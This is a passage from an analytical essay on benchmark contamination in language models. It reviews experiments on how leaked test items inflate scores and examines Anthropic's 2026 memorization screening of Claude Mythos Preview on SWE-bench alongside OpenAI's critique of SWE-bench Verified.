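Marin's developers attribute the lack of a gain to the leaked copies presenting the problems and solutions differently from the test, which may even have led the model to answer in the wrong style. This is plausible, because GSM8K scores can depend heavily on format. In a smaller experiment for *Olmo 3*, the developers added instruction examples with special markers for the turns of a chat. The model then produced these markers in its answers, and its GSM8K score fell from 49.4% to zero, mainly because the scoring program could no longer read the answers. With ordinary text in place of the markers, the score was 46.0%.

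The explanation would be easy to test by giving the model the same problems in the leaked format. A much better score would mean that it had memorized the solutions but could not use them on the usual test, while no improvement would mean that it had probably not learned them well. The published GSM8K score was not inflated in either case, but only in the second could developers expect it to remain uninflated if they changed the prompt.

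### Lost answers or lost practice

The large falls in score are ambiguous too. Most benchmarks come with a training split, a set of similar items that developers are allowed to train on. The Allen Institute removed these along with the test items, including more than 60,000 training examples for DROP. The model trained without them may have scored lower because it had no memorized answers, or because it had less practice with DROP's kind of question. *Olmo 3* acknowledges both possibilities.

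A third training run could separate the effect of memorizing test items from the effect of practicing on the training split. Suppose a model scores 70% on a test when it trains on everything, and 60% when the developers remove both the test items and the training split. If removing only the test items gives a score of 68%, memorization accounts for about two of the ten points and practice for the other eight. If it gives 61%, memorization accounts for about nine.

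Removing the training splits made sense because the institute evaluates its models on both the training and test items of some benchmarks to reduce noise. For these benchmarks, a training item in the data is a leaked test item, and several of these benchmarks did show inflated scores.

The developers had also generated reading questions modeled on the instructions given to people who write such tests, and these improved scores on DROP and SQuAD. They had a language model write 100 new problems for each MATH problem they used. If both runs kept this material, as seems likely, the model still had plenty of similar practice after the removal. This makes lost practice a somewhat less convincing explanation for the lower scores, although DROP's own training examples are closer to its test than any imitation.

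### Where retraining and clean splits agree

In *DataComp-LM*, both methods showed that overlap with the training dataset had little effect on MMLU scores. A 7-billion-parameter model scored about the same on the clean items as on the full test, and removing the matching text before retraining did not lower the score. The retrained model should have done clearly worse if the split had hidden a large benefit, either because the flagged questions were just enough harder to offset it or because it had spread to the clean questions. A small gap between clean and full scores can therefore reflect a small effect of overlap rather than how the test was divided, at least for a model of this size and to within a point or two.

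Agreement between the methods is less reassuring about leaks that neither can detect. The K2 Team warns that decon does not find paraphrased or translated items. Olmo 3 also used decon, so any such items would have been in both of its midtraining runs. Spiesberger and colleagues found duplicates of every MBPP problem when they searched a group of datasets that included a 1% sample of this midtraining data. Both Olmo 3 runs also started from the same pretrained model, so comparing them can't show any benefit from test items in that model's training data.

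Removing more text to catch such items may also remove useful material. A page that quotes a science question may also explain the science. When researchers delete the whole page, as Messmer and colleagues did, a lower score may reflect the loss of the explanation rather than the answer. *DataComp-LM* reduces this risk by deleting only the matching strings. Researchers could also check for this effect by training another model after deleting an equal number of pages on the same subjects that contain no test items.

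Nearly all of these comparisons also stop before post-training, which may be too early. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), a small model trained on leaked GSM8K items lost its advantage during further pretraining but regained some of it after post-training. So a base model that shows no gain from leaked items may still have an inflated score once it is post-trained into a chat model.

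## How repetition, timing and model size change the effect

Developers who retrain a model can only study the leaks already in their data. Other researchers insert test items into training data on purpose, so they can control how many copies the model sees and when. Their experiments test one reassuring explanation for the small gaps between clean and full scores, which is that a model learns almost nothing from a question that appears only a few times among trillions of tokens. That is true of some leaks, but the size of the training data doesn't guarantee it.

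### From one copy to thousands

In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024), Jiang, Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. They added one copy of each test to the training data, either the text alone or the text with the prompt and the answer, and repeated each run with three random seeds. In the table, ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, and SST-2 is a test of classifying sentences as positive or negative.

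| Test | No leak | Text only | Text, prompt and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, F1 | 9.1 | 9.8 | 11.5 |
| News summaries, ROUGE-1 | 24.8 | 26.8 | 28.8 |
| SST-2, accuracy | 48.3 | 54.9 | 51.0 |
| MMLU, accuracy | 22.9 | 23.0 | 23.1 |

On SQuAD and the news summaries, leaking the answers raised scores more than leaking the text alone. On SST-2 and MMLU, the models scored close to chance (50% and 25%), so those results provide little evidence about the effect of leaks. Scores usually rose with the number of leaked copies up to about ten and then fell, and some scores at 20 copies were lower than without a leak. Most later experiments showed no such decline.

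Bordt and colleagues pooled questions from seven multiple-choice tests and inserted some 4 times, some 12 times and some 144 times, at random points in training. They kept 10,000 other questions out for comparison, after deleting near-duplicates so that one question could not give away another. The models in the table trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that a study of a model called Chinchilla found makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation. The scores are in percent.

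| Parameters | Never inserted | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Four copies of a test question in the training data raised the score by about 6 points for the smallest model and almost 16 for the two largest. The largest model had 13 times as much training data as the smallest, so the copies made up a much smaller share of it, yet they helped more. A question can therefore be extremely rare in the training data and still raise the score, if the model has grown along with the data. In preliminary runs, a single copy often added one or two points, too little to measure reliably.

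Test problems have to be repeated more often in the training data to raise scores when a model must write out a solution instead of choosing one. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters, also on 20 tokens per parameter, and included up to 3,162 copies of the 5,000 MATH test problems. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as models trained without the test problems. At around 100 copies, the scores jumped.

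The leak had a measurable effect long before the scores changed. Schaeffer and colleagues also recorded the test loss, which is lower the more probable a model finds the correct solutions, and fitted the formula

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

C is the computation spent on training, and A and α are constants. As C grows, the loss approaches E, so E is the lowest loss a model could reach with unlimited training on the same data source. Without a leak, the estimate of E was 3.594. Almost all the models trained on leaked problems, even on a single copy of the test, had a lower loss than that. With 316 copies, the estimate of E fell to 0.035.

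By this estimate, no amount of clean training could match one copy of the test. But the estimate extrapolates from five small models to unlimited computation and applies to one collection of web text. A collection with more mathematics would probably have a lower E.

A lower loss doesn't always mean a higher score when a model has to write out a solution, because one wrong token can ruin it. If a model gets each token of a memorized solution right 90% of the time, it completes 100 tokens without a mistake about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99%, it succeeds 37% of the time. On a multiple-choice test, a slight preference for the right option is enough to answer correctly. The same small number of copies in the training data could therefore produce a gap between clean and full scores on PIQA or HellaSwag and none on MATH.

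When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the MATH problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to almost zero at every level of contamination they tried, even for models that had scored high on the original problems. Sampling each token from the model's probabilities, instead of always picking the most probable one, cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained larger models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text and inserted test items up to 256 times. With 100 billion tokens of training, a single copy raised accuracy on the inserted items from HellaSwag, PIQA and the trivia test PopQA. Accuracy on other items from the same tests rose slightly for PopQA and in some settings for HellaSwag, but otherwise not at all. In the finetuning experiment on MuSR, by contrast, the gain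 spread to the whole test. If the *Hubble* result is typical of pretraining, leaks at that stage leave the clean score nearly accurate, as long as the matching rule finds the copies.

### A clean split after a complete leak

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether sorting items into Llama 2's four overlap groups would reveal a leak they had introduced on purpose. They sorted SQuAD this way and measured the F1 scores of two of their small models, one of which had trained on every item with its answer.

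| Group | Items | Model without the leak | Model with the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 571 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| Not clean | 9,999 | 9.6 | 11.4 |
| Not dirty | 9,741 | 9.6 | 11.4 |
| Dirty | 856 | 9.2 | 10.2 |

The leak raised the score on the full benchmark from about 9.6 to 11.3. By Meta's reasoning, contamination should raise scores on the dirty items above the average, but they were below it. Jiang and colleagues concluded that similar scores across such groups do not show that a model is immune to contamination.

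The researchers' conclusion is right, but their experiment is a weaker argument against clean splits than it seems. The overlap percentages are identical for both models, so the researchers apparently measured overlap with the training data from before the leak. A search of the contaminated data would have found exact copies of every item and left no clean split. The table therefore shows what happens when a search misses the leaked copies.

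Jiang and colleagues also tested the matching rules by deleting the documents that n-gram rules and Llama 2's rule flagged, then retraining the model. They removed between 3% and more than 30% of the tokens and saw no consistent change in the scores. Most of the deleted text was probably harmless, though a model this small might not have benefited much from real leaks either.

### How fresh text weakens a leak

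Many developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, especially for smaller models, which dilutes any leaked test questions. In a 124-million-parameter model, Bordt and colleagues found that 12 copies of a question raised the score by 18 points at 40 tokens per parameter but had no detectable effect at 300. *Hubble* reports a similar result for larger models. When the corpus grew from 100 to 500 billion tokens with the same inserted copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized less on nearly every task.

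Schaeffer and colleagues extended training to as much as 16 times the usual length, always with new text. Test loss fell in the uncontaminated models but rose in the heavily contaminated ones, because the new text weakened what those models had memorized. The effect of longer training switched from lowering the loss to raising it when the training data contained 32 copies of the test for the 34-million-parameter model, and one copy for a 93-million-parameter model.

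Dilution could mean that the model never learned the items well or that it learned and then forgot them. To distinguish these possibilities, Bordt and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model and inserted all the copies between 20 and 40 training tokens per parameter. The model still did better on the inserted questions at 60 tokens per parameter, but the advantage had disappeared at 140, even for questions it had seen 144 times. This later training used new text, and when the researchers instead repeated the same 100 million tokens, the forgetting stopped before it was complete.

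They then tried this on a partly trained version of OLMo-7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI. They inserted four copies each of HellaSwag, PIQA, ARC-Easy and WinoGrande (a larger successor to Winograd) into its training data, and the average score rose by 17 points. After another 25,000 training steps, which was 13% of the remaining training, 87% of the gain had disappeared. About two points remained on HellaSwag and PIQA, and no significant gain remained on the other two tests.

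The 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo forgot faster, losing 96% of a 15-point gain in about 3,500 steps. When Bordt and colleagues stretched its forgetting curve by a factor of 5.9, the ratio of the two models' sizes, it nearly matched the larger model's curve. This suggests that the amount of fresh text a model needs to forget a leak grows in proportion to its number of parameters.

Part of the forgetting comes from weight decay, a standard feature of training. At every step, the training program shrinks all the model's parameters slightly before it adds the next adjustment. An adjustment made T steps ago has therefore shrunk to roughly

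exp(−λ × γ × T)

of its original size, where λ is the weight decay setting and γ is the average learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. With λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.0003, for example, about 5% is left after 100,000 steps.

In the 124-million-parameter model, forgetting was faster than this formula predicts. Bordt and colleagues therefore used the formula as a cautious estimate of forgetting in models too expensive to experiment on. By this estimate, the adjustments from the first 40% of OLMo-7B's training had shrunk to almost nothing by the end. For the largest Llama 3 model, with an assumed λ of 0.1, this was true only of the first 10%. The estimate is rough, since early adjustments also influence later ones, and it gives little information about leaks in the other 90% of Llama 3's training.

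### Early, late and evenly spread copies

Kocyigit et al. studied timing most closely. They removed test sentences that already overlapped with the training data, then trained translation-capable models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens. During training, they inserted 1, 10 or 100 copies of each of 9,491 test sentences from ten language pairs. They added the copies either 30%, 60% or 90% of the way through training, or spread evenly between 30% and 90%.

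Leaking test sentences with their translations raised the larger model's score by up to 30 BLEU points and the smaller model's by at most about 9. Little of this gain reflected better translation, since the improvement was up to 26 points smaller on a similar test from the following year that had not leaked.

An early leak produced the highest peak in scores, but the gain then faded. With 100 copies, the larger model's German-to-English score peaked at about 70 BLEU and fell to about 40 over the next 100,000 steps. A later leak produced a lower peak but a larger gain at the end of training, and copies spread evenly through training tended to produce the largest final gain. Bordt and colleagues found the same advantage for evenly spread copies in small models tested on multiple-choice questions.

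For *Hubble*, researchers trained six models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, each with copies in a different part of training. The model given copies only in the first quarter showed no sign of having memorized them by the end, while the one given copies only in the last quarter remembered more than one given copies throughout training. This may differ from Kocyigit et al.'s result because "late" copies came in a short burst 90% of the way through training in their translation experiment, but over a whole quarter in *Hubble*. In both studies, the effect of early copies faded most.

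Real leaks will often have lasting effects. Developers usually shuffle web text, so several copies of a popular question would be spread across training. The Allen Institute found complete test sets in midtraining data, which is used near the end of training.

Leaks during finetuning come even later in training. In an experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers finetuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 10,000 clean examples and three copies of each of six mathematics and science tests. The copies made up 27% of the finetuning data, and no further training followed in which the model could forget them. The model averaged 53.3% on these tests, compared with 42.5% for the same model finetuned on 15,000 clean examples. But both finetuned versions scored 77.5% on one of the tests, a set of problems from the AMC mathematics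 competition.

Late exposure doesn't always have such a large effect. In *LeakScale*, Singh finetuned Mistral 7B and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on invented facts needed to complete short database queries or Python programs. Each question offered four values and gave no clue to the right one. For each model and each kind of program, Singh trained two add-on sets of weights, each on the facts for a different half of the questions, so that every question could be scored with and without exposure. After 64 exposures to each fact, accuracy rose from about 25%, the level of guessing, to between 28% and 36%.

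The gains ranged from 3.2 to 10.7 points and were almost the same when Singh reworded the questions. Their size depends on settings such as how strongly the added weights affect the model, so the gains can't be used to correct other scores. But *LeakScale* shows that a benefit can remain after the questions are reworded, unlike the benefit on MATH, where small models had only memorized the wording of long solutions.

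### How post-training brings the lead back

In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim tracked the effect of leaked test items beyond pretraining. They first continued pretraining four released models, Qwen2.5 (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (1 and 4 billion), on 25 billion tokens, with five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP tests inserted into the first 2 billion tokens. They also gave a clean counterpart of each model the same training without the tests. By the end of continued pretraining, the contaminated models' lead over the clean ones was close to zero.

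The researchers then trained both versions on official training sets, which contained none of the leaked items. They used either supervised finetuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, or reinforcement learning, in which it makes many attempts and is rewarded for the correct ones. The contaminated models now led by as much as 4 points, and by more than 2 in every reported case except the smallest Qwen model on GSM8K after supervised finetuning. The leaked items had evidently affected the models in a way that testing the base model could not detect.

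The evidence that the lead returns is stronger than the evidence for its size. The paper's formula gives a 95% margin of error of about 3 to 4 points for a difference on GSM8K's 1,319 problems, so many of the leads are not individually significant. That margin is somewhat too wide, because it ignores that both models answer the same problems. Seven of the eight leads on GSM8K were above 2 points, which would be unlikely if the leak had no effect. But the eight results come from only four pairs of pretraining runs, and the margins don't account for chance differences between runs.

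After supervised finetuning, the contaminated models led only on the leaked tests, but after reinforcement learning they also led, by a smaller margin, on HumanEval and on GSMPlus, a set of altered GSM8K questions. Kocyigit and Yildirim interpret this as a sign of more general learning. The HumanEval result supports that view, but GSMPlus is so close to GSM8K that having memorized the leaked questions could still help.

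Finetuning may also weaken the effect of a leak. Schaeffer and colleagues finetuned their MATH models on the test's official training set. This lowered the test loss of models pretrained on fewer than ten copies of the test, but raised it for models pretrained on more. The heavily contaminated models seem to have lost more from forgetting the leaked solutions than they gained from the extra training. Schaeffer and colleagues used much smaller models than Kocyigit and Yildirim and measured loss instead of scores, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

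A small gap between a base model's full and clean scores therefore doesn't rule out inflation in the score of the chat model made from it. Suppose half of a test leaked early in pretraining and the base model has forgotten it, so the gap is zero. If post-training brings back a three-point benefit on the leaked half, the chat model's full score is 1.5 points too high. Re-scoring the chat model on the same clean split would reveal this without another search of the pretraining data. After reinforcement learning, the gap might still understate the inflation, because some of the benefit could also raise scores on the clean items. If test items leaked into the post-training data, the base model's gap can't reflect their effect.

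### What this predicts for frontier models

Larger models usually gain more from the same copies, but in most of these experiments they also had fewer training tokens per parameter. The table compares pairs of models that trained on the same amount of text.

| Experiment | Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Copies | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bordt and colleagues | 124 million | 56 | 4 | 5 points |
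| Bordt and colleagues | 1.6 billion | 4 | 4 | 20 points |
| Kocyigit et al. | 1 billion | 325 | Up to 100 | Up to 9 BLEU |
| Kocyigit et al. | 8 billion | 41 | Up to 100 | Up to 30 BLEU |

Size and tokens per parameter change together here, so the table can't show how much each contributes. Size alone doesn't reliably predict how much a model gains from a leak. In *LeakScale*, Gemma gained more than the smaller Mistral on database queries but less on Python programs. A model must also have some ability at a task before a leak can help. Kocyigit et al. inserted 100 copies of translations from Wolof, Yoruba and Achinese, languages they had otherwise left out of the training data, and the scores stayed below 2 BLEU.

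Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 37 for the largest. The largest model's ratio is close to that of the 8-billion-parameter translation model. The effect of a few leaked copies should therefore fade much more completely in the smallest Llama 3 model than in the largest.

Meta's 14-point gaps on HellaSwag hardly differed between model sizes, although memorized copies should have helped the largest model much more. This supports the view that the gaps came largely from easier items. However, a ceiling effect could have hidden some of the difference between sizes, because the largest model had less room to improve.

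The OLMo results allow a rough estimate of how long a leak's effect would last in the largest Llama 3 model. OLMo-1B lost nearly all its gain from leaked items over about 12 fresh tokens per parameter. At the same ratio, the Llama model would need about 5 trillion tokens, a third of its training. The effect of a leak in the first half of training would mostly fade by the end, but the effect of one in the last tenth would not. The estimate is uncertain because it extends a pattern from two models to one almost 60 times the size of OLMo-7B, and because forgetting may slow as the learning rate falls toward the end of training.

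These experiments suggest that the gap on a base model should be small when there are few copies, most of them seen early in training and followed by a lot of fresh text. It should be even smaller if the copies lack answers or the test requires long written solutions. The gap should be larger for short multiple-choice items that appear many times throughout training or near its end, especially in a large model trained on relatively little text per parameter. The reassuring explanation, that the copies barely raised scores, is probably right for a single early copy in trillions of tokens, but it is much less convincing for a popular test copied all over the web.

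The pretraining experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and each used exact or nearly exact copies of benchmark items in most of its tests. The post-training experiment used models with at most 4 billion parameters and a short round of reinforcement learning on one kind of problem at a time. Frontier developers use far more reinforcement learning, so the return of the lead after post-training is the result that most needs a larger test.

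## Judging a 2026 case: Claude Mythos Preview on coding tasks

In April 2026, Anthropic compared clean and full scores on three coding benchmarks to find out whether its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, owed its results to memorized solutions. It published the comparison in the model's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks. Because the model is very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to it, so few outsiders could repeat the tests.

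The three benchmarks are versions of SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software. Each problem starts from an issue, a written report of a bug or missing feature in a public software project. The model gets the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. A patch passes if it makes certain failing tests succeed and breaks nothing that worked before. The model never sees these tests. The reference solution is the patch written by the project's own programmers.

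SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 Python projects. Software engineers checked the problems for fairness. SWE-bench Multilingual covers nine programming languages, and SWE-bench Pro has harder problems that require larger changes across several files.

### Looking for memorized patches

Searching the training data for text shared with the benchmarks would help little here. Once a project accepts a fix, every later copy of its code contains it, so a search could flag almost the whole benchmark. Anthropic removed benchmark material from the training data but still saw signs of memorization in all three benchmarks. In one attempt, Mythos Preview worked out and tested its own solution, then wrote the exact helper functions of the reference patch.

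Anthropic therefore looked for memorization in the models' answers. A Claude model, which Anthropic calls the auditor, compared each patch with the reference patch and estimated the probability that the patch came from memory. Copied code counted as evidence if there were other ways to solve the problem, and so did comments with the same distinctive wording. Anthropic told the auditor to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program also flagged patches that repeated many of the reference patch's comments word for word.

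Anthropic ran both checks on every attempt by Mythos Preview and two older models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. (One sentence names Sonnet 4.5 instead, probably by mistake.) If any model's attempt exceeded the threshold, Anthropic removed the problem for all three. It then repeated the comparison at thresholds across the whole range, which avoids the bias of choosing the one threshold with the largest gap.

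Flagging a problem after a single suspicious attempt catches more memorization, but it also produces more false positives. Suppose each of the three models attempted every problem five times and the auditor wrongly flagged 1% of attempts at random. The auditor would flag 14% of the problems even if no model had memorized anything. The share of flagged problems is therefore a poor estimate of how much of the benchmark leaked.

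Judging overlap from models' answers creates another bias. A patch that closely resembles the reference will usually pass the tests, so the filter mostly removes problems that at least one model solved. Removing them tends to lower the score of the model that wrote the suspicious patch, whether it had memorized the solution or arrived at it independently.

### The lead over Opus 4.6

Anthropic chose a reference threshold of 0.7 to catch as many memorized patches as possible. Filtering at that threshold removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. The last column of the table shows each lead minus 3.5 points.

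| Benchmark | Problems | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead | Lowest possible lead at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 500 | 93.9 | 80.8 | 13.1 | 9.6 |
| Multilingual | 297 | 87.3 | 77.8 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| Pro | 731 | 77.8 | 53.4 | 24.4 | 20.9 |

Mythos Preview stayed well ahead at every other threshold too, apart from noise at the strictest settings, where fewer than about 30 problems remained. Anthropic concluded that memorization does not explain the improvement.

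When Anthropic loosened the filter and added flagged problems back, the older models' scores fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. The flagged problems were evidently harder than the rest for the older models but not for Mythos Preview. Anthropic says this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some of the harder problems, which the older models could not solve unaided.

We can estimate the size of this effect by using Opus 4.6's scores to gauge how hard the flagged problems are. Suppose the full 3.5-point reduction occurred on Verified, with 15% of the problems flagged, and Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on both groups. Opus 4.6 would then have scored 84.3% on the clean problems and 61% on the flagged ones. The same drop in log-odds would put Mythos Preview at about 82% on the flagged problems. Its assumed score of 93.9% is 12 points higher, which adds about 1.8 points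 to its full score because those problems make up 15% of the test. With 8% of the problems flagged, the estimate is 2.2 points.

So the memorization that the auditor could detect may have added about two points to a 13-point lead. The real figure could be higher, because Opus 4.6 is not a clean reference and may have memorized some of the same patches. It could also be lower, because a better model may have improved most on hard problems. Neither possibility accounts for memorized solutions that the auditor missed, and Anthropic calls its detectors imperfect without giving their error rates.

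### A simulated model that memorized its whole gain

In *anthropic-error*, GitHub user kmdupr33 wrote a short simulation of what a weak memorization detector might miss. An invented older model solves about 80% of 500 problems. An invented newer model solves the same ones plus half of the rest, and all of its extra solutions are memorized. The program gives every problem a random memorization probability between 0.05 and 0.9, then adds between 0.1 and 0.65 for the memorized ones, capped at 0.9. Many memorized problems therefore still have lower probabilities than ordinary ones.

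In the program's plot of scores, the newer model stays about nine or ten points ahead at every threshold. The plot looks much like Anthropic's, although the newer model is no more capable than the older one.

But the simulation filters each model's problems by that model's own probabilities, so the two scores come from different sets of problems, whereas Anthropic removed the same problems for every model. The table gives the average scores that the simulation's assumptions imply under each kind of filter. The newer model's scores are the same under both.

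| Threshold | Problems left for the newer model | Newer model | Older model, separate filter | Older model, shared filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 500 | 90.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 0.7 | 360 | 89.4 | 80.0 | 84.9 |
| 0.5 | 245 | 89.2 | 80.0 | 86.5 |
| 0.3 | 134 | 89.0 | 80.0 | 88.1 |

With a separate filter for each model, even a perfect detector would leave the newer model with a lead of almost nine points. The problems it had memorized would be removed from its score, but the older model's score would still include its failures on those problems. With a shared filter, which removes the same problems for both models, the lead falls from 10 points to 4.5 at a threshold of 0.7 and to less than one point at 0.3. So even the simulation's weak detector would have revealed the memorization if the program had used a shared filter, as Anthropic did.

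As in Anthropic's results, the older model's score in the corrected simulation falls as flagged problems return, and the newer model's hardly changes. But the simulated lead shrinks by more than half at 0.7, while Mythos Preview's lead shrank by about a quarter at most on Verified and by about a seventh on Pro.

The worry behind the simulation is still fair, because a detector that cannot tell memorized patches from original ones would leave any lead intact. If Mythos Preview's whole lead came from memorized solutions, the auditor must have missed at least 62% of them on Verified and 73% on Pro at the reference threshold. Stricter thresholds should then have caught many of those it missed, unless the auditor gave them the same low probabilities it gave ordinary patches.

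Anthropic also argues that Mythos Preview improved on internal coding benchmarks that are in no training corpus. This is the right kind of evidence because it doesn't depend on how well a matching rule or auditor works. But Anthropic's discussion of memorization doesn't name these benchmarks or give any scores for them, so readers can't tell whether the gains are as large as those on public benchmarks.

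Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 42.3% for Opus 4.6. The contest took place on March 21 and 22, almost a month after Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview, so the model had almost certainly never seen the problems. They require proofs rather than software fixes, but such a large improvement on them also makes it unlikely that memorization accounts for most of the model's lead on coding. Memorization could still have added several points to the coding scores.

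### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

Six weeks before Anthropic published these results, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had created in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the tests reject correct solutions, and models have trained on the problems and their fixes.

To check the tests, OpenAI took 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). About a third of the 138 had tests that depended on details a solver could not know. One required a function named "get_annotation", which the issue never mentioned, so a correct fix with any other name would fail. Another 18.8% had tests for features not mentioned in the issue. In one case, the original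 fix had dealt with three bugs, but the issue described only the third.

Contamination matters more when tests are this arbitrary, because a model that has memorized the project can use information that the task doesn't provide. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI, its developer, considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a new parameter called "edit_only" that the issue did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1.

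Anthropic's auditor would probably miss this kind of memorization. A model that has memorized one name from the release notes can benefit from its training data without copying a solution, because it can write the rest of the patch itself. The result may share little with the reference except that name.

OpenAI's figures also give reason to question Mythos Preview's score of 93.9%, which means it failed about 30 of the 500 problems. Even if all of those were among the 82 flawed problems, which OpenAI describes as extremely difficult or impossible for any model or human, it must have passed at least 51 of the flawed ones. Those 51 account for about ten percentage points of its score. Opus 4.6 failed about 96 problems, so it could have failed all 82 flawed ones.

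A model could pass such problems by recalling memorized details. A strong model might also guess the expected name from conventions in the surrounding code, and OpenAI's reviewers may have been too pessimistic about some problems. In any case, the last ten points or so on Verified are a doubtful measure of programming ability, and most of Mythos Preview's lead could lie there. Its lead on Pro does not depend on these 82 problems, so it is better evidence of real improvement.

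OpenAI also tested whether models could recite the benchmark. It gave GPT-5 the details of each Verified problem, including the reference patch, and up to 15 turns to get GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce them. A second model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix to a Django login function from a short hint. Given only the problem's ID, Gemini produced another Django fix with the correct line numbers.

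The example from Opus 4.5 is weaker. The model quoted a comment and four lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy, but the fix deleted those lines, so they were in the code supplied with the problem. Quoting them shows that Opus 4.5 remembered the library, but not necessarily the fix.

OpenAI doesn't report how many problems each model could recite, or how the models score without those problems. It says that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but gives no figure. The evidence shows that parts of the benchmark had leaked to models from three developers. OpenAI's stronger claim, that progress on the benchmark increasingly reflects exposure to it, is plausible given the flawed tests but not established.

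OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same probing found fewer and milder signs of contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete reference patch from memory. Anthropic continued to report Verified scores. Its filtered comparison was meant to show that the new model was better than the old one, which can be true even if neither would score 93.9% on fresh problems.

### Rewritten chart questions and an omitted test

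Anthropic made different choices for two tests that use images. One of them, CharXiv Reasoning, consists of questions about charts from scientific papers. Anthropic removed training images that matched the test's images, but when it searched the pretraining text for questions with distinctive answers, it found most of the question-and-answer pairs.

Its researchers then rewrote 100 of the items by hand, editing the question or the image so that the answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. For example, a question about the second-highest line in a chart might become one about the second-lowest. A model that had memorized the old answer would get the new item wrong, so this is a stricter check than a paraphrase with the same answer.

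Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview all scored higher on the rewritten items than on the originals. Anthropic concluded that contamination probably contributed little to Mythos Preview's score of 86.1%.

This is good evidence against heavy memorization but not against a benefit of a few points. At that level, the standard error of a score on 100 items is about 3.5 points. The rewritten items may also have been slightly easier or clearer, since all three models did better on them. If they were five points easier, they would have hidden five points of inflation. The other two models' scores are useful for judging the difficulty, but they are not clean references, because those models' developers could have trained on the same public papers and questions.

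Anthropic found no such solution for MMMU-Pro, which draws on university exams, textbooks and quiz sites. Many of its images were in the training data, often because textbooks and homework-help sites had reprinted them. Few of its questions could be rewritten without changing their difficulty. Charts and figures were an exception, but there were few of them, and results on those alone would not have represented the whole test. Anthropic left MMMU-Pro out of the system card because it couldn't determine how much contamination had affected the score.

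Reporting no score was more cautious than reporting a clean split. A large part of the test was in the training data, so the remaining questions might have been few and unusual, as on GPT-3's reading tests. Readers might then have mistaken a small gap between the full and clean scores for evidence that contamination had little effect.

### What developers reported later in 2026

By June, Anthropic was reporting less checking. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives scores of 95% and 95.5% on Verified and refers readers to the April analysis for memorization. That analysis used the earlier models' patches to flag problems, so it can't show which solutions the new model had memorized.

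In April, Anthropic wrote that the reference solutions for SWE-bench Pro had not leaked publicly, although its own auditor had found signs of memorization on the benchmark. In June, it said only that leakage was reduced.

For mathematics, Anthropic relied more on dates, using the March and April 2026 releases of ArXivMath because they were too recent to be in the training data. ArXivMath takes its 71 problems from new research papers. Such a test needs constant renewal. Fable 5.1, released less than three months after Fable 5, has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, so its training data could already include those two releases.

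Private tests last longer but are often small. RiemannBench, a private set of research-level mathematics problems, has only 25. Mythos 5 scored 55% on it and Mythos Preview 43%, but with so few problems, the standard error of each score could be as large as ten percentage points.

By September, Anthropic had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports the Pro, Multilingual and Multimodal versions of SWE-bench, the last of which adds screenshots and design sketches. It gives these results without any memorization screening, even though the April analysis had found signs of memorization on both Pro and Multilingual. Fable 5.1 scored 81.2% on Pro, with no clean score for comparison.

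Anthropic added DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks that its makers wrote from scratch to avoid contamination. Fable 5.1 scored 67.4%. New tasks can still have flawed tests. When Anthropic reviewed failed attempts, it found that DeepSWE's hidden tests, often written for a single reference solution, had rejected some patches that were equally good or more thorough. OpenAI had found the same flaw in Verified.

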